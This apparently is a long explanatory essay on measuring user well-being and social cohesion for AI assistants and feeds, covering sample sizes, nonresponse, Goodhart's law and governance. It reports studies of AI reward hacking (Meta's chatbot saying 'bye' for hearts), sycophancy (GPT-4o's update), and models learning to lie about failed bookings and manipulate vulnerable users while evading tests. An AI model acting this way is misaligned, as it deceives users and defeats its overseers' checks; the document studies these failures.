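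Past experiments can make short-run and long-run effects look linked when they are not. Suppose a company takes a hundred old tests and randomly relabels who was in which group, so that no true effects remain. In some tests, one group will by chance contain more enthusiasts, who use the product more both in the first week and six months later. Across the hundred tests, the measured short-run and long-run effects will then appear closely linked. The company can remove this false link by splitting each test's users at random and measuring the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. It also needs at least as many long experiments as there are early outcomes in its index, and few companies have enough.

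A few long experiments are still worth running, because they can show whether an index learned some other way is accurate. For a well-being index, this means following people for a year or more, and including enough of them to detect a small effect.

### How many people a small effect takes

Rearranged, the formula used earlier for the smallest effect a trial can detect, *d*, gives the number of people it needs in each group:

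$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes have effects of at most 0.05 standard deviations, so 0.03 is a realistic effect to plan for. Detecting an effect that size takes 16/0.03², or about 17,800 people in each group.

This assumes that people's answers contain no random error. With a reliability of 0.6, a true effect of 0.03 shows up as about 0.023, and the number needed becomes

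$$n \approx \frac{16}{0.6 \times 0.03^2} \approx 29{,}600$$

in each group. The correction is for planning from a true effect. An effect that researchers have already measured with a noisy questionnaire includes the noise, and correcting it again would count the noise twice.

Those figures include only people who answer. If fewer than 2% do, as with Kuaishou's pop-up questions about videos, the company has to ask about 1.5 million people in each group. If it tests for only a week and sees 15% of the final effect, it needs about 45 times as many answers. To reward a single video for its effect of 0.000003 points on life satisfaction, it would need almost 6 trillion people in each group.

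A company can reduce the number of people it needs by asking everyone twice, some days apart, and averaging the answers. This raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers the number needed from 29,600 to 23,700. The company can also ask people before the test begins and adjust for their first answers. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.59, as the Texan women's did over two weeks, this reduces the number needed by about a third. Over a year, the correlation would probably be weaker and the reduction smaller.

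### People who stop answering

Larger samples reduce random error, but they don't correct the bias that arises when harmed users are less likely to respond. Suppose everyone rates their life 7 with the old version of an assistant. The new version leaves 90% of users unaffected and lowers the other 10% to 5, so the true average falls by 0.2 points. If 80% of the unaffected users answer the final survey but only 40% of the harmed ones do, the average among those who answer is about 6.9, so the measured fall is about half the true one.

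The bias can also run the other way. If the new version helps 10% of users make friends, and they then lose interest in the assistant, a survey inside the app will miss many of these successes. In both cases the average is wrong by about 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that error is 0.05 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of 0.03 standard deviations that the company recruited tens of thousands of people to find.

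Short tests also include too many heavy users. A seven-day test reaches everyone who opens an app daily, but only about a quarter of those who open it once a month. If heavy users like a change that puts occasional users off, the test will make the change look better than it is.

Researchers often correct for missing answers with weights. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers they received by characteristics such as age, region, activity and time on the platform, so that the people who answered resembled users in general. This works for traits the company has on record, but it doesn't help if miserable users are more likely to stop answering than others of the same age and habits.

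A gap in response rates between the two groups is a useful warning. In the example of the harmful assistant, 80% of people with the old version answer the survey, compared with 76% of people with the new one. A company should publish both rates and email the survey to everyone who entered the test, including people who have since left. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the new version could drive away some unhappy people while keeping others who would otherwise have left.

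Judged on delay and noise alone, before any system starts optimising them, the four kinds of measure suit different uses:

| Measure | Typical delay | Main source of noise | Use it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Months to a year | Everything else that happens in a person's life | Judging large changes, or a year's changes together; a guardrail against serious harm |
| Experience sampling | Minutes for one report, weeks for a stable average | Ordinary swings in mood, and missed prompts | Judging a change in a test lasting several weeks; checking early whether users feel worse |
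| Time well spent | Seconds to a day | Very few answers, and weak predictions of the missing ones | Ranking items alongside other signals; judging a launch |
| Social capital and cohesion | Months for a survey of users, a year or more for a national index | Elections, wars and other events; too few groups to compare | Long-run monitoring; judging a change in a large trial that randomises whole groups |

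## What optimisation does to each measure

A company can collect more answers to reduce noise and wait longer for late effects, but neither fixes the problem that arises when it trains a system to raise the score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, stated the original form of Goodhart's law, which is that a stable pattern in data tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

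Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in conditions where the old link between the measure and the good no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that doesn't pass through the good.
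- Adversarial: people or systems with aims of their own game the measure.

### Choosing partly for luck

In the regressional case, a score is the true value plus random error. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, then on average

$$\text{true lead} = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}} \times \text{measured lead}$$

If 60% of the variation in scores is real, a system chosen for scoring two units above average should turn out 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units better than average, because the other 0.8 units were luck. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this shortfall occurs with any inexact measure.

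The 60% is the real share of the variance in measured effects between candidate systems, not between people. The calculation assumes a company that tests many possible changes to its assistant, comparing two groups of 7,500 users for each change. The changes' true effects on mood have a standard deviation of 0.02, and each test has a random error of about 0.0163, both in standard deviations of mood. The real share is therefore 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.0163²), or 60%. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

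| Measure | What differs | Real share | True lead behind a measured lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled mood | Nothing | 60% | 1.2 |
| Trust, as part of a cohesion index | The company randomises whole offices of 50 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Life satisfaction | True effects are half as large | 27% | 0.5 |
| Time well spent | Only one user in ten answers | 13% | 0.3 |

Even in the last row, the winner is better than average, so this variant alone leads to disappointment more than harm. But that conclusion depends on the bell-curve assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, higher scores among the top candidates are associated with worse results.

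Suppose a company scores a thousand candidate versions of a product and picks the one with the highest score. Five of them use a trick that adds 7 units to the score but makes the product 3 units worse. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and accounts for 60% of the ordinary variation in scores, the other 995 will rarely score above 5, so the company will almost certainly pick one of the five.

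### Extremes, broken links and gaming

People who watch one or two lectures in an evening may truthfully say that their time was well spent. If the value of an evening with *x* lectures is 2*x* − 0.2*x*², two lectures are worth 3.2 and ten are worth zero. A straight line from zero through the result for two lectures would predict 16 for ten. The platform's data was accurate, but it included nobody who had watched ten lectures. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this extremal failure is harder to foresee than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

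The causal variant of Goodhart's law can occur without extreme scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers got better ratings, because informative answers tend to be long. Training a language model on that reward model's scores can then make its answers longer without making them more informative.

Gaming involves more than one party. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it was meant to monitor. The table gives invented examples of these three variants for each measure.

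| Measure | Extremes | Broken causal link | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Users who rate everything 10 may be afraid to complain | Satisfied people are more often married, so an assistant nudges users towards weddings | A product team moves its survey to the week before Christmas |
| Sampled mood | Someone cheerful at every prompt may be avoiding anything difficult | Cheerful people type exclamation marks, so an assistant coaxes users into typing them | An assistant saves its warmest messages for the minutes before a prompt |
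| Time well spent | A feed of nothing but lessons exhausts people | Relaxed viewers give kinder answers, so a platform credits whatever it shows on Sundays | Video makers beg viewers to tap "satisfied" |
| Cohesion index | In a town where everyone trusts everyone, fraud is easy | Trusting towns have many clubs, so an app enrols every resident in one | A council surveys only its long-settled streets |

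In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer warned that if a government made happiness its official target, officials would have a reason to manipulate the figure and citizens would have a reason to misreport how they felt. Question order had a large effect in Gallup's surveys, so a ministry could raise the average before an election by moving its political questions to the end, without inventing any answers. Citizens who wanted a new hospital might understate their satisfaction.

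A single citizen gains almost nothing by lying in a well-being survey, since one answer barely moves a national average. Organised groups are a more realistic danger, and AI companies face it too. Thousands of users who resented losing a favourite model could agree to rate both its replacement and their own lives at 0.

### Leaving out something people value

An accurate measure can still cause harm if it is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several goods and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. In one example, the goods are a feed's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, but because attention and screen space are limited, their squares can add up to at most 100.

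The designers tell the system to maximise the first two goods, which are easier to measure. With invented starting amounts, the feed might develop like this:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and community well-being (each) | Score the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

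The score rises throughout, but total value rises only until the midpoint and ends below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any level one cares to name. It doesn't matter which goods the designers left out or which algorithm they used. The conditions are:

1. The goods compete for limited resources, and people want more of each.
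2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. This holds, for example, when extra amounts of each good matter less and less and the goods contribute separately to the total.
3. At least one omitted good can fall far enough to do that much damage.
4. The system goes on optimising the same objective to its limit.

In the table, the loss stops because diversity and community well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem also doesn't establish when the turning point comes. A company that stopped optimising midway would have done a lot of good. Removing spam may improve all four goods at once.

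Life satisfaction leaves out less than the other measures of individuals because people can take into account whatever matters to them, but it still omits anything they don't know about. A mood score leaves out whether the beliefs that make people cheerful are true, and time-well-spent answers leave out everything that happens after the session. All three omit people who don't use the product, such as a sister the user no longer rings. Cohesion indices include some of those people, but a town can become more cohesive while its residents' health gets worse.

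Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In the first, the system must leave every good omitted from the objective at its current level, so any gain in the score is a real gain. But this requires a list of the omitted goods and a way to monitor them. If the designers had those, they could have put the goods in the objective.

The second remedy is to keep changing the objective so that it contains the goods that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement quality are scarce, so the designers are right to raise them. Once all four goods reach 5, the designers should stop or switch objectives. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond. If the company releases a new model every few months, surveys of life satisfaction a year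 after a change are too slow to meet the second condition.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its chatbot to get more heart emojis. Users of Meta AI can give a reply a heart, called a "Love" reaction, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They therefore judged long-term success by retention and did not measure how users' lives went.

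The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Before anyone optimised for it, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The team then trained three new versions. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but they differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

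| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users did give more hearts, though the increase for the moderate version could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 19%, given the margin of error. The aggressive version raised the rate from 1 heart per 1,000 replies to about 1.3. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

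The "bye" column shows what Han and colleagues call reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is the causal variant, because a good conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart, and saying goodbye early doesn't make the conversation good.

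Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate version and judged that it struck a healthy balance, although its use of "bye" had almost tripled. They had checked that their reward model didn't simply give longer replies higher scores, a well-known problem, and reply length hardly changed. But the chatbot raised its score by saying "bye" more often, which they had not guarded against.

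### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public explanations, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

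In its second, more specific explanation, OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including the reward based on user ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

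A weighted sum shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the main signal and 2 points above it in user ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, even though the main signal is as accurate as before.

The tests that OpenAI required a model to pass before launch did not include one for sycophancy, and the company said it would add one. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This weighting should reduce the reward for flattery that users soon see through, but it would still reward flattery they continue to believe.

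### Changing the person who answers

Unlike a blood test, a self-report can change because a system has altered the person's standards, beliefs or wishes, even if nothing else has improved. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep going. She ends up eating badly but sincerely reports that she is satisfied.

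To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let a person's way of judging outcomes change along with the outcomes. In their main example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would rate that at −100. The converted Bob rates each further conspiracy video at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him and keeping him converted for *H* steps earns

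$$-100 + 100(H - 1)$$

which is positive whenever *H* is greater than 2. The system never has to falsify a rating.

This is a problem for optimising long-term well-being, because the further ahead a system looks, the more time it has to make up for any initial loss from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a system that optimises ratings in this way always has an incentive to influence people if its horizon is long enough. A shorter horizon can remove some of these incentives but may create others, such as an incentive to flatter.

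Using only a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. A therapy chatbot trained on what its user wanted at first would keep encouraging his unhealthy habits of thought, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so restrictive that the system often did nothing.

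Some influence is welcome. The same numbers could apply to a man who dislikes opera, hears a lot of it at an assistant's suggestion and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics may not identify which changes are legitimate, but note that people help each other acceptably without a complete theory.

Life satisfaction is probably the easiest of the four measures to distort, since people's answers depend partly on their standard for a good life, which a system can influence. Momentary mood depends less on such standards, but a system can still raise it with comforting falsehoods. A feed can shape people's tastes until they find whatever it shows them worthwhile. Cohesion surveys are open to the same influence when they ask about trust and belonging, but much less so when they record who helped whom.

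In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim it had succeeded. In other conversations, it learned to encourage harmful choices the user was inclined to make.

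The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in one setting susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect on the behaviour but improved the test results. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though in some cases the trained model switched to subtler manipulation.

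Another language model played the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of its reactions were unrealistic. The descriptions also made the susceptible users fairly easy to spot. The experiments therefore can't show how common such behaviour is in real products, but they do show that a system can learn it without anyone intending it, even with a model that was small by 2024 standards.

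Averages would hide this kind of harm. If 2% of users lost 2 points of life satisfaction on a scale with a standard deviation of 2, the average would fall by 0.04 points, or 0.02 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier, a company would need about 40,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. If it could identify the vulnerable users in advance, it would need only 16 in each group.

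### Pushing less hard

Several kinds of Goodhart failure get worse as optimisation gets stronger, so one response is to optimise weakly. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs tend to avoid the extremal kind. Meta's results also support moderation, since the smaller weight on hearts produced about a third of the larger weight's gain with a quarter of its loss in helpfulness.

But many small optimisation steps can have a large combined effect. At each step, Meta's researchers had the chatbot write four replies and trained it on the best one. If replies containing a certain trick always won, and the model fully learned from each round of choices, a trick that began in 0.1% of replies would appear in about 0.4% after one round, 6% after three and 64% after five. Meta also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which slows this process, but its most aggressive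 version still learned to say goodbye too often.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests setting a standard to reach, as a guardrail does, instead of a score to maximise. He also describes how limits turn into targets. After regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines scheduled crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have worked longer than before. Similarly, a company with a floor for life satisfaction might let satisfaction fall to that floor to increase engagement.

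### Rotating the questions

A company can also draw its survey questions at random from a large pool and keep the current selection secret. Video makers then can't coach viewers on the exact wording, and an assistant can't prepare users for one particular question. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people see what earns rewards. It can also seem unfair to those whose income depends on the result. A company could weaken that objection by publishing what it is trying to measure but not the questions.

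Changing survey questions makes it harder to compare one year with the next, because wording and order affect the answers. Keeping a few questions fixed allows comparison, but people will learn to game them.

Rotating the questions also does not protect against a flaw they all share. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects to measure learning more broadly, which achieves little if the pupils cheat in every test. Similarly, if an assistant has persuaded someone to expect less from life, she will probably give a higher answer to any question about her satisfaction.

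### Keeping a measure out of training

The most useful check is a measure that plays no part in training the system. If scores on the trained question rise but users don't see their friends more often or sleep better, the company has reason to suspect the scores. It works best when its errors come from a different source than those of the trained measure, so a second questionnaire that users fill in on the same evening is a weak check.

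Anderson and colleagues propose asking people who opt in how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers first to evaluate the system, and to train it only where researchers had validated them. They also want companies to repeat the evaluations after each major update. Evaluating first makes sense, but a measure validated before training may become unreliable once a system is trained on it. Meta's correlation of 0.95, for example, came from chatbots that nobody had trained to get heart reactions. A company that trains on follow-up answers therefore needs another measure to check them against.

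Using the held-out measure to choose between versions also makes it less reliable, though more slowly. If twenty versions are equally good, the highest-scoring one will on average appear about 1.9 standard errors better than the rest by chance. A company can limit this by using the measure only to reject versions that do clearly worse, and by keeping a second measure that it checks perhaps once a year.

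The check must also be able to stop a launch. OpenAI's expert testers didn't rely on user ratings, but in April 2025 the company overruled the doubts some of them had.

Reports from people who don't use the system are especially valuable because it can't influence them in conversation. An assistant might talk a user into being content with less social contact, but it would have no chance to persuade her sister. With both women's consent, a company could ask the sister how often the two talk and whether she could count on the user for help. Few users would agree to this, and those who did would probably have better relationships than most.

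## Combining the measures, and who decides

Every measure of well-being or cohesion has faults, but the faults differ, so a company will usually want several measures. It then needs a way to resolve conflicts between them and someone with the authority to choose what they should measure.

### One choice, two answers

Suppose a company is choosing between two replacements for its assistant, a soothing one and a challenging one like those in the breakup example. A six-month trial compares both with the current version, and the table gives the effects in standard deviations.

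| Measure | Weight | Floor | Soothing | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time well spent | 0.4 | none | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Sampled mood | 0.3 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Time with other people | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.047 | 0.026 |

The soothing assistant easily gets the highest weighted sum. But the company could make time well spent its main objective and set minimums for the other three measures. The soothing assistant would then miss a minimum because its users see too little of other people, and the company would launch the challenging one.

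A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between goods. With these weights, a gain of 0.01 in time well spent makes up for a loss of 0.04 in time with other people. The challenging assistant would score highest if time with other people had a weight above about 0.24 and the other weights shrank in proportion. As with indices of cohesion, statistics can't determine what the weight should be.

Ruan and colleagues extend the exchange to money. They propose that AI systems maximise

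$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F$$

where Π is profit, engagement or output, *F* is flourishing, and α and β are weights. On this formula alone, enough profit can compensate for any loss of flourishing, which is one reason they also want safeguards against unacceptable losses.

Floors rule out such trades, but they need precise measurement. With 5,000 people in each group, each effect has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, a new version that changes nothing will appear to fall below at least one of the three floors about 40% of the time. With 20,000 people in each group, the figure is about 7%.

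A floor set relative to the previous version also allows a slow decline. Ten releases that each lower life satisfaction by 0.015 would all pass, although together they lower it by 0.15. The company should therefore set its floors relative to a fixed starting point.

### Dashboards and the slow loop

A dashboard shows people all the results and leaves the decision to them. Managers looking at the table could ask why users of the soothing assistant spent less time with others, and whether those users had merely stopped seeing people they disliked. But a dashboard doesn't require managers to act on bad results, as OpenAI's flattering update showed.

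A long list of metrics can also make it hard to tell which ones matter. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, note that platforms may track hundreds or thousands of metrics. They want each platform to publish the few it uses to judge the teams that build its feeds, since those show what the company is really trying to achieve.

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposes adjusting a fast system through a slower process run by people. His post for the Partnership on AI sets out five steps:

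1. The company chooses a well-being measure, with the involvement of the people affected.
2. It finds a proxy that it can collect from those people and estimate for outputs the system hasn't produced yet.
3. It judges the product team by that proxy.
4. The team changes the ranking formula, or something else, such as adding a tool that limits screen time.
5. The company keeps checking whether the measure is still the right one, and replaces it if not.

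The algorithm still ranks posts in a fraction of a second, while the team adjusts it every few months based on new surveys. This slow loop lets people respond to side effects that nobody included in the formula.

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" followed part of this process. The company asked a panel of thousands of people what they had found meaningful, and trained a model to predict their answers. It told investors that related changes to its video recommendations had cut time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. So a large company can accept people using its product less, at least for a while. But users had no say in choosing the measure, and Stray found no public evaluation of the effect on well-being.

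Teams learn much faster from engagement data than from surveys of people's lives. In 2016, YouTube's engineers found around 150 ways to increase watch time, some of which added as little as 0.2%. If each had added 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by 35%. Life satisfaction surveys can't detect gains this small nearly as quickly, so a team judged on both measures will probably get better at raising watch time unless it must reverse a year's changes when survey results are poor.

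Stray and colleagues add that human managers work with aggregate results, while an algorithm can adapt to individuals. A slow loop based on averages could therefore miss a small group of users who are doing badly.

### Proposals for testing and training

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep a group of users on an unchanged version for at least 12 months. Platforms would compare this group with everyone else on retention, users' reported experiences, and wider harms and benefits, then publish the results. An independent auditor would check the experiment, because a platform could neglect the old version to make the new one look better. The comparison would serve as the slow loop's yearly test, and the unchanged version would provide a fixed starting point for any floors.

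They also want every platform to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, meaning what users want on reflection. Platforms would have to disclose how they measure that value but could choose their own method. One method mentioned is tracking daily active use, so a company could meet the disclosure rule while measuring little more than retention.

Rakova describes IEEE 7010-2020, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE, as a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, the standard collects hundreds of existing measures. It also recommends measuring users' well-being before and after a product change, and comparing that change with the change among non-users. If users' life satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 7.1 while non-users' rises from 7.0 to 7.2, users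 have lost 0.1 points relative to non-users.

Ruan and colleagues' "return on flourishing" lacks this comparison in its basic formula:

$$\text{RoF} = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}$$

Here *C* is the cost, and the numerator is the change in flourishing over time. The stated aim is to measure what an intervention added to what would have happened anyway, but the formula would still record a gain for the users in the example. The IEEE method corrects for changes that affect everyone by comparing users with people who chose not to use the product, though a randomly chosen group on the old version would be a better comparison.

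Two other proposals concern how developers train assistants. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal for their opt-in well-being mode, in order of cost:

- The cheapest scores a single reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view.
- A more expensive one trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and uses its predictions to reward replies along the way.
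- The most expensive compares whole conversations by what users say later, and favours those that lead to less regret or greater clarity.

They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Only the third signal uses what people report later. The first would be far easier to train on, but researchers would have to check that the features predict better outcomes. Anderson and colleagues would combine several targets in a weighted sum, with weights that depend on what kind of help the user has chosen, and set limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

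Denton and colleagues at Google call for "long-horizon alignment", which would balance immediate usefulness against the effects of repeated use. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A one-month trial might have detected only the gains. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. They don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare, and they leave open how to turn long-term evidence into a training signal.

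### What companies say and what benchmarks test

AI companies increasingly say they aim for more than engagement. In August 2025 OpenAI said it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people had done what they came to do, though it also watched whether they returned. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model should consider users' long-term flourishing, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about them is. Elon Musk has said that X aims to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", although its published formula combines predicted engagements. These statements of intent don't show how much weight the companies give well-being when it conflicts with use.

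Benchmarks can check part of what a company claims. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, introduced in 2025, tests models with questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, health, money, meaning and faith. Other language models grade the answers. Ruan and colleagues report that the first test, of 28 models, found particular weaknesses in faith and spirituality, character, and meaning.

The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean to keep strong areas from hiding a weak one, but this has a limited effect. A model that scores 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh gets about 77 overall, compared with 81 on an ordinary average. Requiring a minimum score above 30 in each area would flag this model's weak result.

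HumaneBench, also from 2025, gives models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It tests each model as normal, then with an instruction to put well-being first, and then with one to disregard well-being. Under the last instruction, about two-thirds of the models switched to harmful behaviour. This is useful to know before a launch, and a company can cheaply repeat the test after every update.

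But both benchmarks use graders to judge how a model behaves. A grader can tell whether a reply suggests ringing a friend, but not whether the user rings or whether the friend answers. Graders could have given GPT-4o's advice good marks without learning that people in the British trial were no better off for receiving it. Graders also apply the benchmark's idea of a good life, and people may disagree about whether that idea should include faith.

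A trial could randomly assign people to models with high or low scores and follow them for several months. If people using the high-scoring models did no better, a company would have little reason to treat the score as evidence of well-being.

### Goods that users did not ask for

Even an accurate measure leaves open whether a provider may steer users towards goods they didn't ask for. The argument that it may runs as follows:

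1. An assistant or feed influences people's lives, whatever its provider is aiming at.
2. People have considered goals that their choices in the moment often work against.
3. The provider can find out what those goals are and which outputs serve them.
4. Serving people's considered goals entitles the provider to steer them, even if they haven't asked.
5. Therefore, the provider may steer users towards goods they did not ask for.

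Stray defends something like the first premise when he argues that large-scale optimisation is already happening, and that there is little reason to think ignoring its effects would be better. This is convincing for a feed, which has to rank something first, but less so for an assistant asked to tidy up a spreadsheet. The premise also makes the provider responsible for its influence without showing what direction that influence should take.

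Experimental evidence supports the second premise. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt that those based on their ideal preferences were a better use of their time and left them better off, and they were more willing to pay for a service that provided them and to use it again. These were people's judgements of recommendations, so they don't show that anyone's life went better months later.

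One objection to the third premise is that people's values differ. Tech Policy Press' *The Moral Lighthouse Artificial Intelligence and the World We Want* describes ubuntu, an idea from sub-Saharan Africa that a person's flourishing is inseparable from their community's. Someone who holds that view and someone who prizes independence may want different advice about a job far from home. Anderson and colleagues reply that when an assistant challenges a user, it should justify the challenge by the user's stated goals. This helps when people have stated their goals, but the developers still decide whether to train on regret, clarity or something else.

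Privacy is also a problem, because the provider has to follow users to learn whether its advice served their goals. Anderson and colleagues point out that the engagement data that companies now optimise can also shape people's lives, and they want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. But they also want the assistant to watch for lost sleep, growing distress and dependence, which requires it to know a lot about each user. Judging a new version takes only a sample of volunteers, and outside researchers could hold their answers. Continuous monitoring is harder to justify, and users should be able to refuse it without losing the rest of the mode.

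The fourth premise is the weakest. Knowing that a friend wants to quit smoking doesn't entitle anyone to hide his cigarettes. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means overriding a person's choices for his own good. Suppose the man whose friend missed his birthday dinner asks an assistant to write an angry message. Anderson and colleagues would let him choose between a "concierge", which does what he asks, a "collaborator", which thinks it through with him, and a "coach", which challenges him. The coach might remind him that he had hoped to keep the friendship and suggest waiting until morning, but it would write the message if he insisted.

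An assistant that quietly wrote a milder message would also be steering him towards something good, but he couldn't object because he wouldn't know. The coach's influence is much easier to defend because he chose the coach's role, heard the reason for the advice and could overrule it. This supports only the narrower conclusion that a provider may steer people who have agreed to it, if it does so openly and they can refuse.

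A provider's commercial interests give users another reason to withhold that authority. A company that earns more when people keep talking may be too quick to conclude that talking is good for them. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, which would make the conflict of interest harder to hide but would not remove it. Moehring and colleagues also want independent auditors to check disclosures, since a company could publish one set of metrics and judge its staff by another.

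Opt-in modes also leave most people with the default. Staff who ran recommender systems told a Partnership on AI workshop that only one or two per cent of users ever adjust a control. If the same share chose a well-being mode in an assistant with 100 million users, at least 98 million would keep the default. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels can also steer people, and want companies to audit both.

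Moehring and colleagues would make the long-term feed the default for minors, and for everyone in countries whose laws allow governments to require it. For adults, a company could ask every new user to choose, with neither option selected in advance. The company needs much less justification to remove flattery from its default assistant, because that only corrects a bias its own training introduced.

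### Who could consent for a town

A user who chooses the coach can consent only for herself. If the coach changes how often she sees her sister, that also affects the sister, who has not consented. An attempt to improve social cohesion affects many people in the sister's position, including some who have never used the product.

Stray says it isn't obvious how a platform would ask a billion users what to optimise for. In December 2012, Facebook asked about a billion users to vote on policy changes that would abolish such votes. About 670,000 people took part, fewer than one in a thousand, and 88% opposed the changes. The result would have been binding only if 30% of users had voted, so Facebook went ahead. Even a binding vote would have left out everyone without an account.

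A smaller group can give more detailed input than ticking a box. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that metrics can look objective and so take political decisions out of democratic control. It recommends involving the affected communities in building the metrics, for example by asking people which of two posts should rank higher. Min Kyung Lee and co-authors used comparisons like this with a food-rescue charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that received food compared possible deliveries, and their answers were used to build a model of each participant's priorities. The models then voted on where each donation should go.

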